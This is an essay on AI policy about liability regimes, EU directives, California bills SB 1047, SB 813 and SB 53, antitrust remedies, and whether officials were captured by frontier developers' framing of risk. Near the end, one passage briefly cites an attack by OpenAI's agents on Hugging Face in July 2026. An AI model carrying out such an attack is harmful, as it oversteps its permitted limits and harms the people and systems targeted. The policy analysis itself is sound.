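Liability works badly for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer is worth $500 billion, a $10 trillion disaster threatens it no more than a $500 billion one. Liability also works badly when nobody can trace the harm to a developer. If an attacker locks a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn which model the attacker used, and even if it does, a court may blame only the attacker.

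Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed an answer to the first problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, in circumstances that could have led to harm too large for any company or insurer to cover. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still can.

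Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of $10 million. The system also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the disaster, a court would need to add $100 million to the damages for the smaller accident, because the developer has only a one-in-ten chance of paying that amount. A developer who expected this would be willing to spend up to $10 million before release to remove the risk of disaster.

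American law would have to change before courts could award the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts usually reserve such damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil wants them available without either. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so an accident that did $1 million of damage could not normally support $100 million in punitive damages.

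The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If a dangerous model causes no trouble until it causes a catastrophe, no court can charge for the risk beforehand. Someone also has to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and the best evidence would often come from tests that developers and AI safety institutes already run. This form of liability would therefore depend on frontier evaluations.

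### Europe's two directives

In September 2022, before the vocabulary of frontier risk reached governments, the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One revised the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims that require proof of fault.

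Fault is hard to prove when the evidence is inside a company's model. The European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence. In some circumstances, it would also have required courts to presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

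On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but considers the proposal's prospects poor even before the summit. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* says the proposal was "always on shaky ground". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that technology companies had also been pushing for simpler rules.

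Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also justified the withdrawal by saying that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). This argument is strange because, as Baker McKenzie points out, fault-based claims now depend entirely on national law. Poland, which held the Council's presidency, had wanted to keep working on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

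None of these explanations involves frontier risk. Even if the AI Act had left legislators tired of AI rules, as a critic could argue, frontier models would be only a small part of the cause, because the Act was mostly about everyday uses.

The product liability directive became law in 2024. It brings software under strict, no-fault liability for the first time, according to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*. People can claim for psychological harm and property damage of any amount (Inside Privacy). Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and by June about a third had published draft bills (Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). The directive covers products put on the market after 8 December (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*).

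The surviving directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination. A patient injured by a hospital's defective diagnostic software could claim without proving that anyone was careless, but the directive would not help a tenant whom a screening tool rejected because of race. The withdrawn directive would have helped that tenant. The Commission had given discrimination in AI-assisted hiring as an example of a claim that directive would make easier. Its withdrawal left liability for unfair decisions unchanged, while Europe strengthened liability for physical harm.

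### SB 1047 and the duty of care

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was the most serious American attempt to combine frontier rules with liability. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If a developer broke the law and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. Even for the cheapest model covered, the first penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

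SB 1047 did not require a licence. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told a hearing that developers would not need the government's permission to build or release a model, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, so the companies that favoured frontier rules and those that favoured rules on uses were briefly on the same side. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, also opposed it. The eminent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

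Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, took an unusual position in a July 2024 letter. It asked legislators to rely more on liability and less on detailed rules, by dropping most pre-harm enforcement and holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. A court would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had been careful enough. This was convenient, since no such catastrophe had happened and a company might be unable to pay for one, but it is also close to what many people who favour liability would recommend.

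Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He thus relied on the use-based framing to reject a liability provision. SB 53 replaced the duty of reasonable care with a duty to publish and follow a safety framework. That is a clear loss for liability, but the loss came before SB 53, and there is no sign that Newsom would have signed a stronger bill in 2025.

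### Certification in exchange for protection

The most direct attempt to trade liability for safety oversight was SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025. Under the bill, private bodies would certify AI models and applications, and certification would protect companies in court. McNerney's office said in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* that certified developers would be "eligible for certain legal protections."

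Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the bill. Dean Ball, then a fellow there, had proposed something similar in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers who volunteered for private oversight would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball thought the certifying bodies should compete and that government should authorise and supervise them.

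An older version of the idea came partly from a developer. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops a proposal first released in 2019 by Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Because the scheme is compulsory, governments wouldn't need to offer companies protection from lawsuits to persuade them to join.

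SB 813 originally offered far more protection from liability than Ball's plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called it "near total immunity" for personal injury and property damage. Its staff imagined a company that puts certified software in its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer, because only intentional misconduct would remove the protection.

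The staff also worried that certifying bodies would lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify as certifiers. Its hope of helping to run the system gave legislators good reason to look closely at the terms, even if its belief in the system was sincere.

Developers' interest in escaping liability doesn't fully explain who supported and opposed the bill. Hinton and Bengio signed a letter backing the private certification version, according to Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it despite the immunity, partly because it would have kept industry out of the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed it because of the immunity, arguing that courts could already consider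 a good safety standard when deciding whether a company had been careful.

Legislators then reduced the protection in stages, which successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) record.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can rebut this |
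| January 2026 | No special protection; the bill centres on a state standards commission |
| September 2026, as signed | An audit that follows an identified standard is evidence, but does not decide the case |

Certification does not protect a developer from being sued. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes such an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm, though a favourable one may still impress a jury. The text doesn't require developers to have an audit. A state agency has until 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, who may take payment from the companies they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

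Legislators removed the liability shield from the plan. By July 2026, AI safety groups supported the bill without the shield, while technology trade associations still opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). California had also strengthened liability in the autumn it passed SB 53. A separate law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously.

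### Safety frameworks in court

Published safety frameworks could make some lawsuits easier to win. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can decide that the whole industry has been careless. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The crews would have heard the forecast if they had had working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owners of these tugs responsible.

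In the hospital case, suppose the developer had promised in its framework to test the model's hacking ability before release, then skipped the test. The hospital's lawyers could use the framework to show that the developer knew about the danger and had a practical way to reduce it. If the developer had kept every promise, it would cite the framework in its defence, and the hospital would have to show that the promises were too weak. That would be harder to show if every other developer had promised equally little.

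Frameworks are less useful for the lawsuits people have brought, because most of these concern harms that frameworks barely mention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge treated the app as a product and let most of her claims proceed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to release the model before a rival. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the parents can prove the allegation, the practice of testing before release will give them a standard to hold the company to.

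Rules on uses and liability also overlap. In July 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The claims could proceed without a new AI law or a legal category for frontier models.

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI under federal product liability rules. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers publish technical information about their models. Neither bill had become law by autumn 2026. Of the two, Lummis's bill better supports critics' fear that disclosure will replace compensation, although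 its protection depends on who uses the model rather than on frontier risk.

A newer Senate proposal uses a term from liability law, but the reported enforcement powers all belong to the government. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. In negligence law, by contrast, people who are harmed can enforce a duty of care themselves and collect damages. The FRONTIER Act also relies on government action, including civil or criminal penalties for companies that defy an order, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These government powers could protect people from disasters too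 large for anyone to compensate, but they won't compensate the victims of smaller ones.

### Proposals to change the industry's structure

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, made the fullest case for structural remedies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and the applications built on them. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some of them also compete in the upper ones.

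If a start-up trains its model on Google's cloud, Google has reasons to charge it more or give it chips later, because Google also sells its own models. A rule requiring equal treatment would forbid this, but a regulator would have to detect violations. Separating the cloud business from the model business would remove the motive. Narechania and Sitaraman point to older laws on banks, railways and other basic services that used both methods. They also recommend stricter antitrust enforcement and a public option, in which the government itself provides computing.

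Separation could leave the market more concentrated. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and cloud companies have supplied much of the money. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. A model developer that lost such an investor might charge more, fall behind or close.

In November 2024, in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help its larger competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, saying that a forced sale might have unintended consequences in a changing market, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. Anthropic helped defeat this structural remedy, but its argument was about money and competition, not catastrophic risk.

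Competition authorities kept examining AI while governments were building testing institutes. The Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and developers could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. Britain's competition authority reviewed several of the same partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and blocked none. Developers' framing of frontier risk is an unlikely explanation, because the authority had its own staff and legal tests.

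Frontier policies have also included measures aimed at market structure. Biden's 2023 executive order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to protect competition in AI and ordered a pilot programme of public computing for researchers. Wiener said SB 1047 would make cloud prices transparent so that start-ups had "a shot" at getting computing power. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. These measures are much weaker than breaking up companies, but the policymakers behind them evidently saw no conflict between regulating frontier models and changing the market.

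Senator Bernie Sanders goes further on both ownership and safety. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He and Representative Greg Casar later proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the second bill as unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Sanders, at least, remains concerned about who owns advanced AI even though he fears the technology itself.

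### Antitrust exemptions for safety

The frontier framing conflicts most directly with structural remedies when developers ask for permission to cooperate. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay products would be especially risky because it would restrict what customers can buy. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence legislation. The effort involved Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and it became more important once Amodei and other executives called for slower development that September.

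The safety argument against breaking up the industry is the one Amodei made for coordination. Each developer might prefer that everyone take another three months to test, but none can do so first without risking falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Developers in the model take less care in order to win, and adding more developers can make a disaster more likely. If the model is right, a breakup could be dangerous unless something else restrained the new competitors.

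But in the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners. So an exemption that let developers compare their progress could make the race more dangerous, even if one that let them agree on precautions made it safer.

The competition case is Sacks's objection about cartels, which has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Under an AI exemption, developers could similarly agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

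Courts have been unsympathetic even to sincere safety arguments for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said prevented cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that an industry must take such an argument to Congress and cannot decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. The developers' supporters are now doing so, which is the proper route, but Congress would have to judge the argument and not just accept it.

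The scope of an antitrust exemption therefore matters. Telling a competitor about a new way to trick models into giving weapons advice does little harm to competition, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share such information in March 2025 without a new exemption. Agreeing on release dates is much riskier for competition, because customers would wait longer and pay more whether or not the delay made anyone safer.

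Some cooperation doesn't need an antitrust exemption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a government or private oversight body could pass safety information between developers, since sharing it directly might break antitrust law. Legislation could also impose a pause. Competitors who stop because a statute orders them to are not conspiring, and legislators rather than the companies would decide when they could start again.

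## Were officials captured or persuaded?

Officials considering an antitrust exemption for AI safety have to decide how far to trust developers' account of the danger. Governments faced a similar decision in 2023, when they adopted the frontier approach. There are at least four explanations for that choice, and more than one can be true of the same official.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that officials heard the argument that a few models might soon help people build weapons, checked it and had good reasons to agree. If so, they should have answered objections in their papers and changed or rejected the weak parts of the developers' proposals.

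Officials may instead have relied on developers because they were the only experts available. Britain's technology department had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, including staff at the new AI Safety Institute, according to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's February 2024 consultation response. If dependence explains why officials adopted developers' framing, they should have borrowed most when they had few staff and become more critical as they hired. This is hard to check in Britain because several senior recruits came from developers.

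Political convenience is another possibility. Testing let a government act quickly, without a new law, against a danger that worried voters. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25 percent said the same of its benefits. If convenience was the main reason, we would expect governments to have preferred visible, low-cost measures and to have changed their language when the politics changed.

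Financial regulation shows how politics and belief can combine. James, in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, used public documents and 17 interviews to explain why American rules against systemic risk varied so much between 2008 and 2018. Banks faced strict rules early on, which regulators relaxed from 2017. Asset managers faced lax rules until 2015 and moderately strict ones afterwards. James attributes these differences to regulators' beliefs about how stable financial markets are, and to pressure on their agencies' reputations from politicians, industry and civil society. The beliefs changed as regulators learned from experience and as new people replaced them.

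This explanation competes with simple theories of capture, but it may be compatible with cultural capture. A regulator who believes that markets correct themselves resembles the regulators Kwak described, and an industry may have helped form that belief.

Cultural capture should show up as trust in developers that the merits of their claims don't explain. Officials would question developers' claims less closely than other people's, and those with ties to developers would see the danger differently from equally well-informed officials without such ties. Kwak conceded that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision, so evidence can only make that explanation more or less likely.

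### How much adoption proves

Adopting the developers' framing is weak evidence that a government has been captured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have captured 100 governments and persuaded another 100 with good arguments. If 90 percent of the captured governments and 80 percent of the persuaded ones adopt the framing, there are 90 captured adopters and 80 persuaded ones. (Some persuaded governments accept the argument but have other priorities.) If all we know about a government is that it adopted the framing, the probability that it was captured is 90 out of 170, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent before we knew that.

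Suppose we also learn that the government never studied alternatives. Say 60 percent of captured governments skip this step, but only 20 percent of persuaded ones do. That leaves 54 captured and 16 persuaded governments among the adopters, so the probability of capture rises to 54 out of 70, or 77 percent. The second observation is much stronger evidence than the first because captured and persuaded governments differ much more in how often they skip the study than in how often they adopt the framing.

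The second step assumes that the two observations are independent given each explanation, so a persuaded government that adopts the framing must be no more likely to skip the study than one that doesn't. This could easily be false, because a government persuaded that the danger is urgent may adopt the framing and skip the study for the same reason. If half of the persuaded adopters skipped the study out of urgency, 40 of them would remain instead of 16, and the probability of capture would be only 57 percent.

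Adding another explanation also weakens the result. Suppose another 100 governments simply depended on the available experts and behaved the same way as the captured ones, so 90 adopted the framing and 54 of those skipped the study. Learning that a government that adopted the framing also skipped the study then raises the probability of capture from 33 to 44 percent. Skipping the study is good evidence against persuasion in this example, but it can't distinguish capture from dependence.

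The result also depends on the initial estimate. With the original numbers, someone who starts by giving capture a 25 percent chance ends at 53 percent, while someone who starts at 75 percent ends at 91 percent.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) is mainly about this starting point. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that few people have described the problem in detail. The paper describes the harms captured safety rules could do and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Longterm Wiki's own summary attributes the risk to technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few firms.

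These are good reasons to begin with a fairly high estimate. But complexity and high stakes also make an honest government more likely to depend on developers' help. Metcalf also defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. That definition is closer to Stigler's theory than to Kwak's, and it leaves open whether officials came to share the developers' outlook.

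### Four tests

Better evidence would come from behaviour that the explanations predict differently. The table gives rough predictions for four tests.

| Explanation | Did officials examine alternatives first? | Did they keep the framing when evidence turned against it? | Did they impose duties that developers opposed? | Did officials without ties to developers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Yes, unless the danger seemed urgent | No | Yes, where the duties were worth having | Yes |
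| Dependence on experts | Few, because they knew of few | Until they had experts of their own | Rarely at first | Only if they used the same experts |
| Political convenience | Only those that were politically acceptable | For as long as it was useful | When voters or allies demanded it | If they faced the same pressures |
| Cultural capture | Few, or only as a formality | Yes | Rarely | Less often |

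None of these tests is decisive. Developers sometimes oppose a duty because it is a bad idea, and a rule they welcome may still be a good one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a game-theory model in which some well-designed rules improve safety and leave both the developer and the companies that adapt its AI model better off. Developers' support for such a rule would not be evidence for or against capture.

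The tests also require official records. Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news articles, which are a poor source on the options officials considered and rejected.

### Britain in 2023

British officials did examine alternatives in 2023, but the frontier approach was not among them. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), signed that March, compared four options:

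- make no changes
- ask existing regulators to apply a set of non-binding principles, at a net cost of £168 million over ten years
- give those regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, with support from central government, at a net cost of £351 million
- create a central AI regulator and rules similar to the EU's, at a net cost of £7.5 billion

Officials preferred the legal duty. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, research for the government, also compared a central regulator with changes to sector rules, and estimated that changing sector rules would reduce AI revenue less.

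The impact assessment favoured light regulation partly because officials assumed that complying with either lighter option would cost each AI business a tenth as much as complying with EU-style rules. Another reason is that they put no monetary value on preventing harm, although they thought the EU-style option would benefit consumers most. If these choices show sympathy with industry, the sympathy was with AI businesses in general. The summary lists risks to health, privacy and fairness, and does not mention weapons or loss of control.

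Eight months later the same government hosted the Bletchley summit and opened a testing institute. Its October paper on frontier capabilities and risks described the danger but did not address which remedy to choose. In a public consultation, the UK government (2023) had asked for views on legal responsibility and how to regulate foundation models. The consultation ran from 29 March to 21 June 2023 and drew 409 written responses, according to RPC's *UK Government publishes response to AI White Paper consultation*. Officials therefore had relevant advice by the summer, but they didn't publish a reply until February 2024, when the institute was already testing models.

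So the frontier approach does badly on the first test. This is partly excusable because an impact assessment estimates what regulation will cost businesses, and voluntary testing imposed no legal duties.

The February 2024 response is much better evidence of independent thought. The UK government still thought it was better to regulate how most AI systems were used, but it explained why the most capable general-purpose models needed an exception. One flaw in such a model could cause harm in many sectors at once. No single regulator was responsible for these models, and many regulators struggled to enforce existing law against their developers.

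Its main illustration was a case of hiring discrimination, not a catastrophe. An invented job applicant, Ms Smith, is rejected by an accountancy firm's recruitment software. A British company built the software on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment data. Equality law would usually hold only the accountancy firm responsible, although the developer might be better able to fix the problem. Officials used this everyday harm to argue for duties on developers, and they could not have copied that argument from papers that mostly set such harms aside. It is the best evidence in the British record that officials had thought the question through.

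On the second test, the consultation gave officials a reason to doubt one of the developers' concepts. Half the respondents thought compute was an inadequate basis for deciding which models to regulate. Officials agreed that it was imperfect and said they preferred to use capabilities where possible. They kept a compute threshold as one of two provisional measures, alongside capability benchmarks, because some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do. Anderljung and colleagues had given much the same reason, but it is a good one, and officials had responded to the criticism.

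Britain fails the third test because it has imposed no duties on frontier developers. In February 2024 officials said they were exploring licences and permits for models, which a couple of respondents had suggested. But their conditions for any new law put the burden of proof on those who want regulation. Officials would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, find that existing legal powers were insufficient, and be confident that a law wouldn't unduly dampen innovation or competition.

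Cultural capture could explain that reluctance, but so could political convenience. The government was also reluctant to impose new duties on ordinary AI businesses, and had said in 2021 that it wanted Britain to be an "AI superpower". Its spending did favour frontier AI, however. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators build AI skills, a tenth of what it had promised the taskforce the year before.

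The fourth test gives a mixed result. Most respondents doubted that existing law would assign responsibility for AI fairly, and many thought foundation models might need rules of their own. Only a few raised existential risk. The published summary doesn't separate companies from other respondents, so we can't tell how many of these people had ties to developers. The House of Lords warned against focusing on distant catastrophe. People outside the developers' circle seem to have supported duties on developers more readily than the emphasis on disaster.

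Dependence and convenience explain the British decisions of 2023 better than cultural capture does. Officials admitted the dependence when they described the new institute's purpose, writing that "we do not fully understand what the most powerful systems are capable of". That was true, even if an official captured by developers might also have written it, and setting up a public body to find out what the systems could do was a sensible response.

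### California from 2024 to 2025

California examined more alternatives before it chose. In 2024 its legislature debated a duty of care for frontier developers in SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft, invited comments and described the feedback in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Some commenters described developments beyond those in the draft, and several discussed the evidence for current risks or whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. Others wanted the state to avoid overregulation and reward companies for competing on safety. The final version came out in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

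This was a better process than Britain's, but it had the opposite gap. British officials compared several ways of regulating AI but left out frontier rules. The Californian experts' job was to advise on frontier models, so they could disagree about what to require of developers without asking whether frontier models were the right thing to regulate. The debate before the 1991 Gulf War that Entman described was limited in a similar way.

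Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored how people used the models, but he later signed SB 53, which ignores this too and has the same compute threshold. SB 53 does leave out SB 1047's duty of care, which most leading developers had fought. Political convenience explains his reversal better than a change of mind about model-level rules, although ordinary lobbying probably contributed.

The legislature does better on the third test than the governor. It passed SB 1047 despite the developers' opposition, and it removed the legal immunity from SB 813 after its committee staff criticised that provision. The staff, who specialised in legal liability, judged a safety proposal by its effect on injured people. Officials who had absorbed the developers' outlook would probably have asked first whether the proposal made models safer.

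California also offers some evidence that people without ties to frontier developers reached the same view. Fei-Fei Li, one of the leaders of Newsom's expert group, had opposed SB 1047. Her company, World Labs, had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, so her commercial ties were to the camp that preferred rules on how AI is used. Her group still recommended more transparency from frontier developers and more checking by outsiders. Li was an adviser, not an official, and her agreement on transparency doesn't mean she accepted every claim about catastrophe. But friendship with Anthropic or OpenAI probably doesn't explain her group's advice.

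The second test is hard to apply fully in either place, because much of the evidence since 2023 has supported the framing. Officials at FERC, the American energy regulator, kept blaming a supply shortage after market monitors sent them data pointing to market power. Officials who believed in frontier risk have not faced comparable evidence against their view. If several generations of larger models had been no more dangerous than their predecessors, we could have seen which governments closed their testing institutes.

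The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closest to contradicting the developers' framing. It showed that testing just before release can come too late, though it also supported the wider claim that advanced models are dangerous. Members of Congress had proposed powers over the internal use of models in the FRONTIER Act that same summer, so some legislators were not committed to intervening only at release.

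### Severe danger and the choice of remedy

Whether officials were captured is a separate question from whether they were right. The frontier framing could be correct even if a minister adopted it to please a famous executive.

The case that the developers' framing was correct is stronger than it was in 2023, because Mythos Preview did much better than other models in the British institute's simulated network attack in 2026. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in a few models, a government can address them by supervising a few companies, whereas rules on uses would have to reach every possible attacker or protect every possible victim. The UK government argued in 2024 that companies that rent a model can't easily find its hidden abilities, so the duty to find them has to fall on someone who can.

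The advantage of dealing with only a few companies may not last. Scores on the institute's hacking tests rose quickly in the year before Mythos Preview, so other developers will probably catch up, and some of them will publish their models' weights. Supervising the frontier then gives everyone else valuable time to prepare, but it doesn't remove the danger.

The main reply to this defence is that the danger is severe, but its severity doesn't settle which remedy to use. A model that could help someone make a virus might justify testing the model, but it might also justify screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works whichever model the buyer used, including an open model that no developer controls. Britain made DNA screening a priority for 2024 in the same document that discussed duties on developers. A British law then coming into force also required minimum security in internet-connected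 consumer products, which makes some cyberattacks harder with or without AI.

*Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article, takes the reply further. It argues that legislators can't gather enough knowledge to write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology, that agencies are slow to update rules, and that general laws on injury, contracts and crime adapt better because they don't depend on predictions about technology. This is a good criticism of a compute threshold fixed in a statute, but it is much less convincing for a disaster that kills thousands of people. Most of those laws would give the victims a remedy only afterwards, and no company could pay for it.

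A badly chosen remedy also does more harm when the danger is severe. The game-theory model of weak regulation supports putting some duties on developers, but it doesn't show whether those duties should be tests, licences, audits or liability.

Capture would also be hardest to notice when officials move from accepting a danger to choosing a remedy. Outsiders can repeat a hacking test to find out whether a developer exaggerated, but they can't see how 2023 would have gone with a different remedy. The tests that convinced officials of the danger measured models, so they don't show how much safer a hospital would be if the government had spent the same money on its network.

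## What would make officials less dependent on developers' framings?

British officials in 2023 never compared the frontier approach with the other options they had costed. A better procedure might have made them do so, whether they skipped the comparison because of capture, haste or a shortage of experts. Scholars of capture have proposed many such procedures, but mostly to guard against money and the promise of jobs. Wei and colleagues suggest remedies for most of the kinds of influence they studied, but for group identity, relationships and status they write "N/A; additional research needed".

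Kwak thinks some of the older remedies could still help, by loosening ties between officials and industry, strengthening other groups or demanding better evidence. He isn't very hopeful, though, since officials who hold a view because people they admire hold it may not know where it came from, whereas those who favour a company for money would switch sides for a better offer.

### Limits on changing jobs

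Kwak suggests a longer ban on former regulators lobbying their old agency. This could weaken officials' sense of belonging to the same group as the people they regulate. Former staff could still do technical work for a company, so an agency would lose little, but the ban also wouldn't have stopped Elizabeth Kelly from joining Anthropic after she ran the American institute.

A ban on hiring people who recently worked for a developer would do much more harm. A three-year ban would probably have kept Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving out of Britain's institute. It would probably not have excluded Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, although his ideas had shaped developers' safety frameworks. The ban would therefore have deprived governments of people who understood the models without keeping out developers' framing.

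An agency without such people has to ask the companies to explain their own products. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe work on this dependence by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In a very complex industry, even a regulator who wants only to serve the public may depend on insiders. Dividing an industry among several regulators, a common precaution against collusion, could increase that dependence by leaving each regulator with fewer experts.

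McCarty recommends making regulators' careers and training less dependent on the industry they regulate. This has worked to some extent elsewhere. Moss and Carpenter report that the Food and Drug Administration and two other American health agencies built their own scientific expertise, which helped them stay more independent than the federal firearms bureau. But building expertise takes years and steady funding, and the American testing centre has neither a large budget nor a settled director.

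In the meantime, an agency could hire from developers and keep each recruit away from decisions about their former employer. It could also build a strong professional identity among its staff, which seemed to protect Dutch financial supervisors. But neither precaution would change what a recruit believes about AI risk.

### Bringing in a third party

Under negotiated rulemaking, an agency invites competing interest groups to work out a proposed rule together. Kwak thinks this could balance their influence and replace informal contacts with open ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried it in the 1980s and was generally praised for avoiding lawsuits, but critics complained of a "closed shop" because uninvited groups had no say.

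Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) go further in *Tripartism*, proposing that a public-interest group have full access to the regulatory process and its own right to take action against violations. A company that won over the agency could still face action from the group.

They want to prevent harmful capture but keep cooperation, which the usual precautions, such as rotating staff, tend to destroy. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows the problem. A company cooperates by complying in good faith instead of evading the rules, and an agency cooperates by being flexible instead of punishing every technical breach. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 4.

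An agency that cares only about its own score will always be harsh, so the company evades and both get 2. Now suppose the agency also gives some weight to the company's score:

- If the weight is below a quarter, the agency is still harsh to everyone.
- Between a quarter and a half, it is flexible with a company that complies and harsh with one that evades, so the company complies and both get 3.
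- Above a half, it is flexible even with a company that evades.

Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable because some sympathy for the company improves regulation. Too much sympathy ruins it, so the public-interest group's role is to act when the agency becomes too sympathetic.

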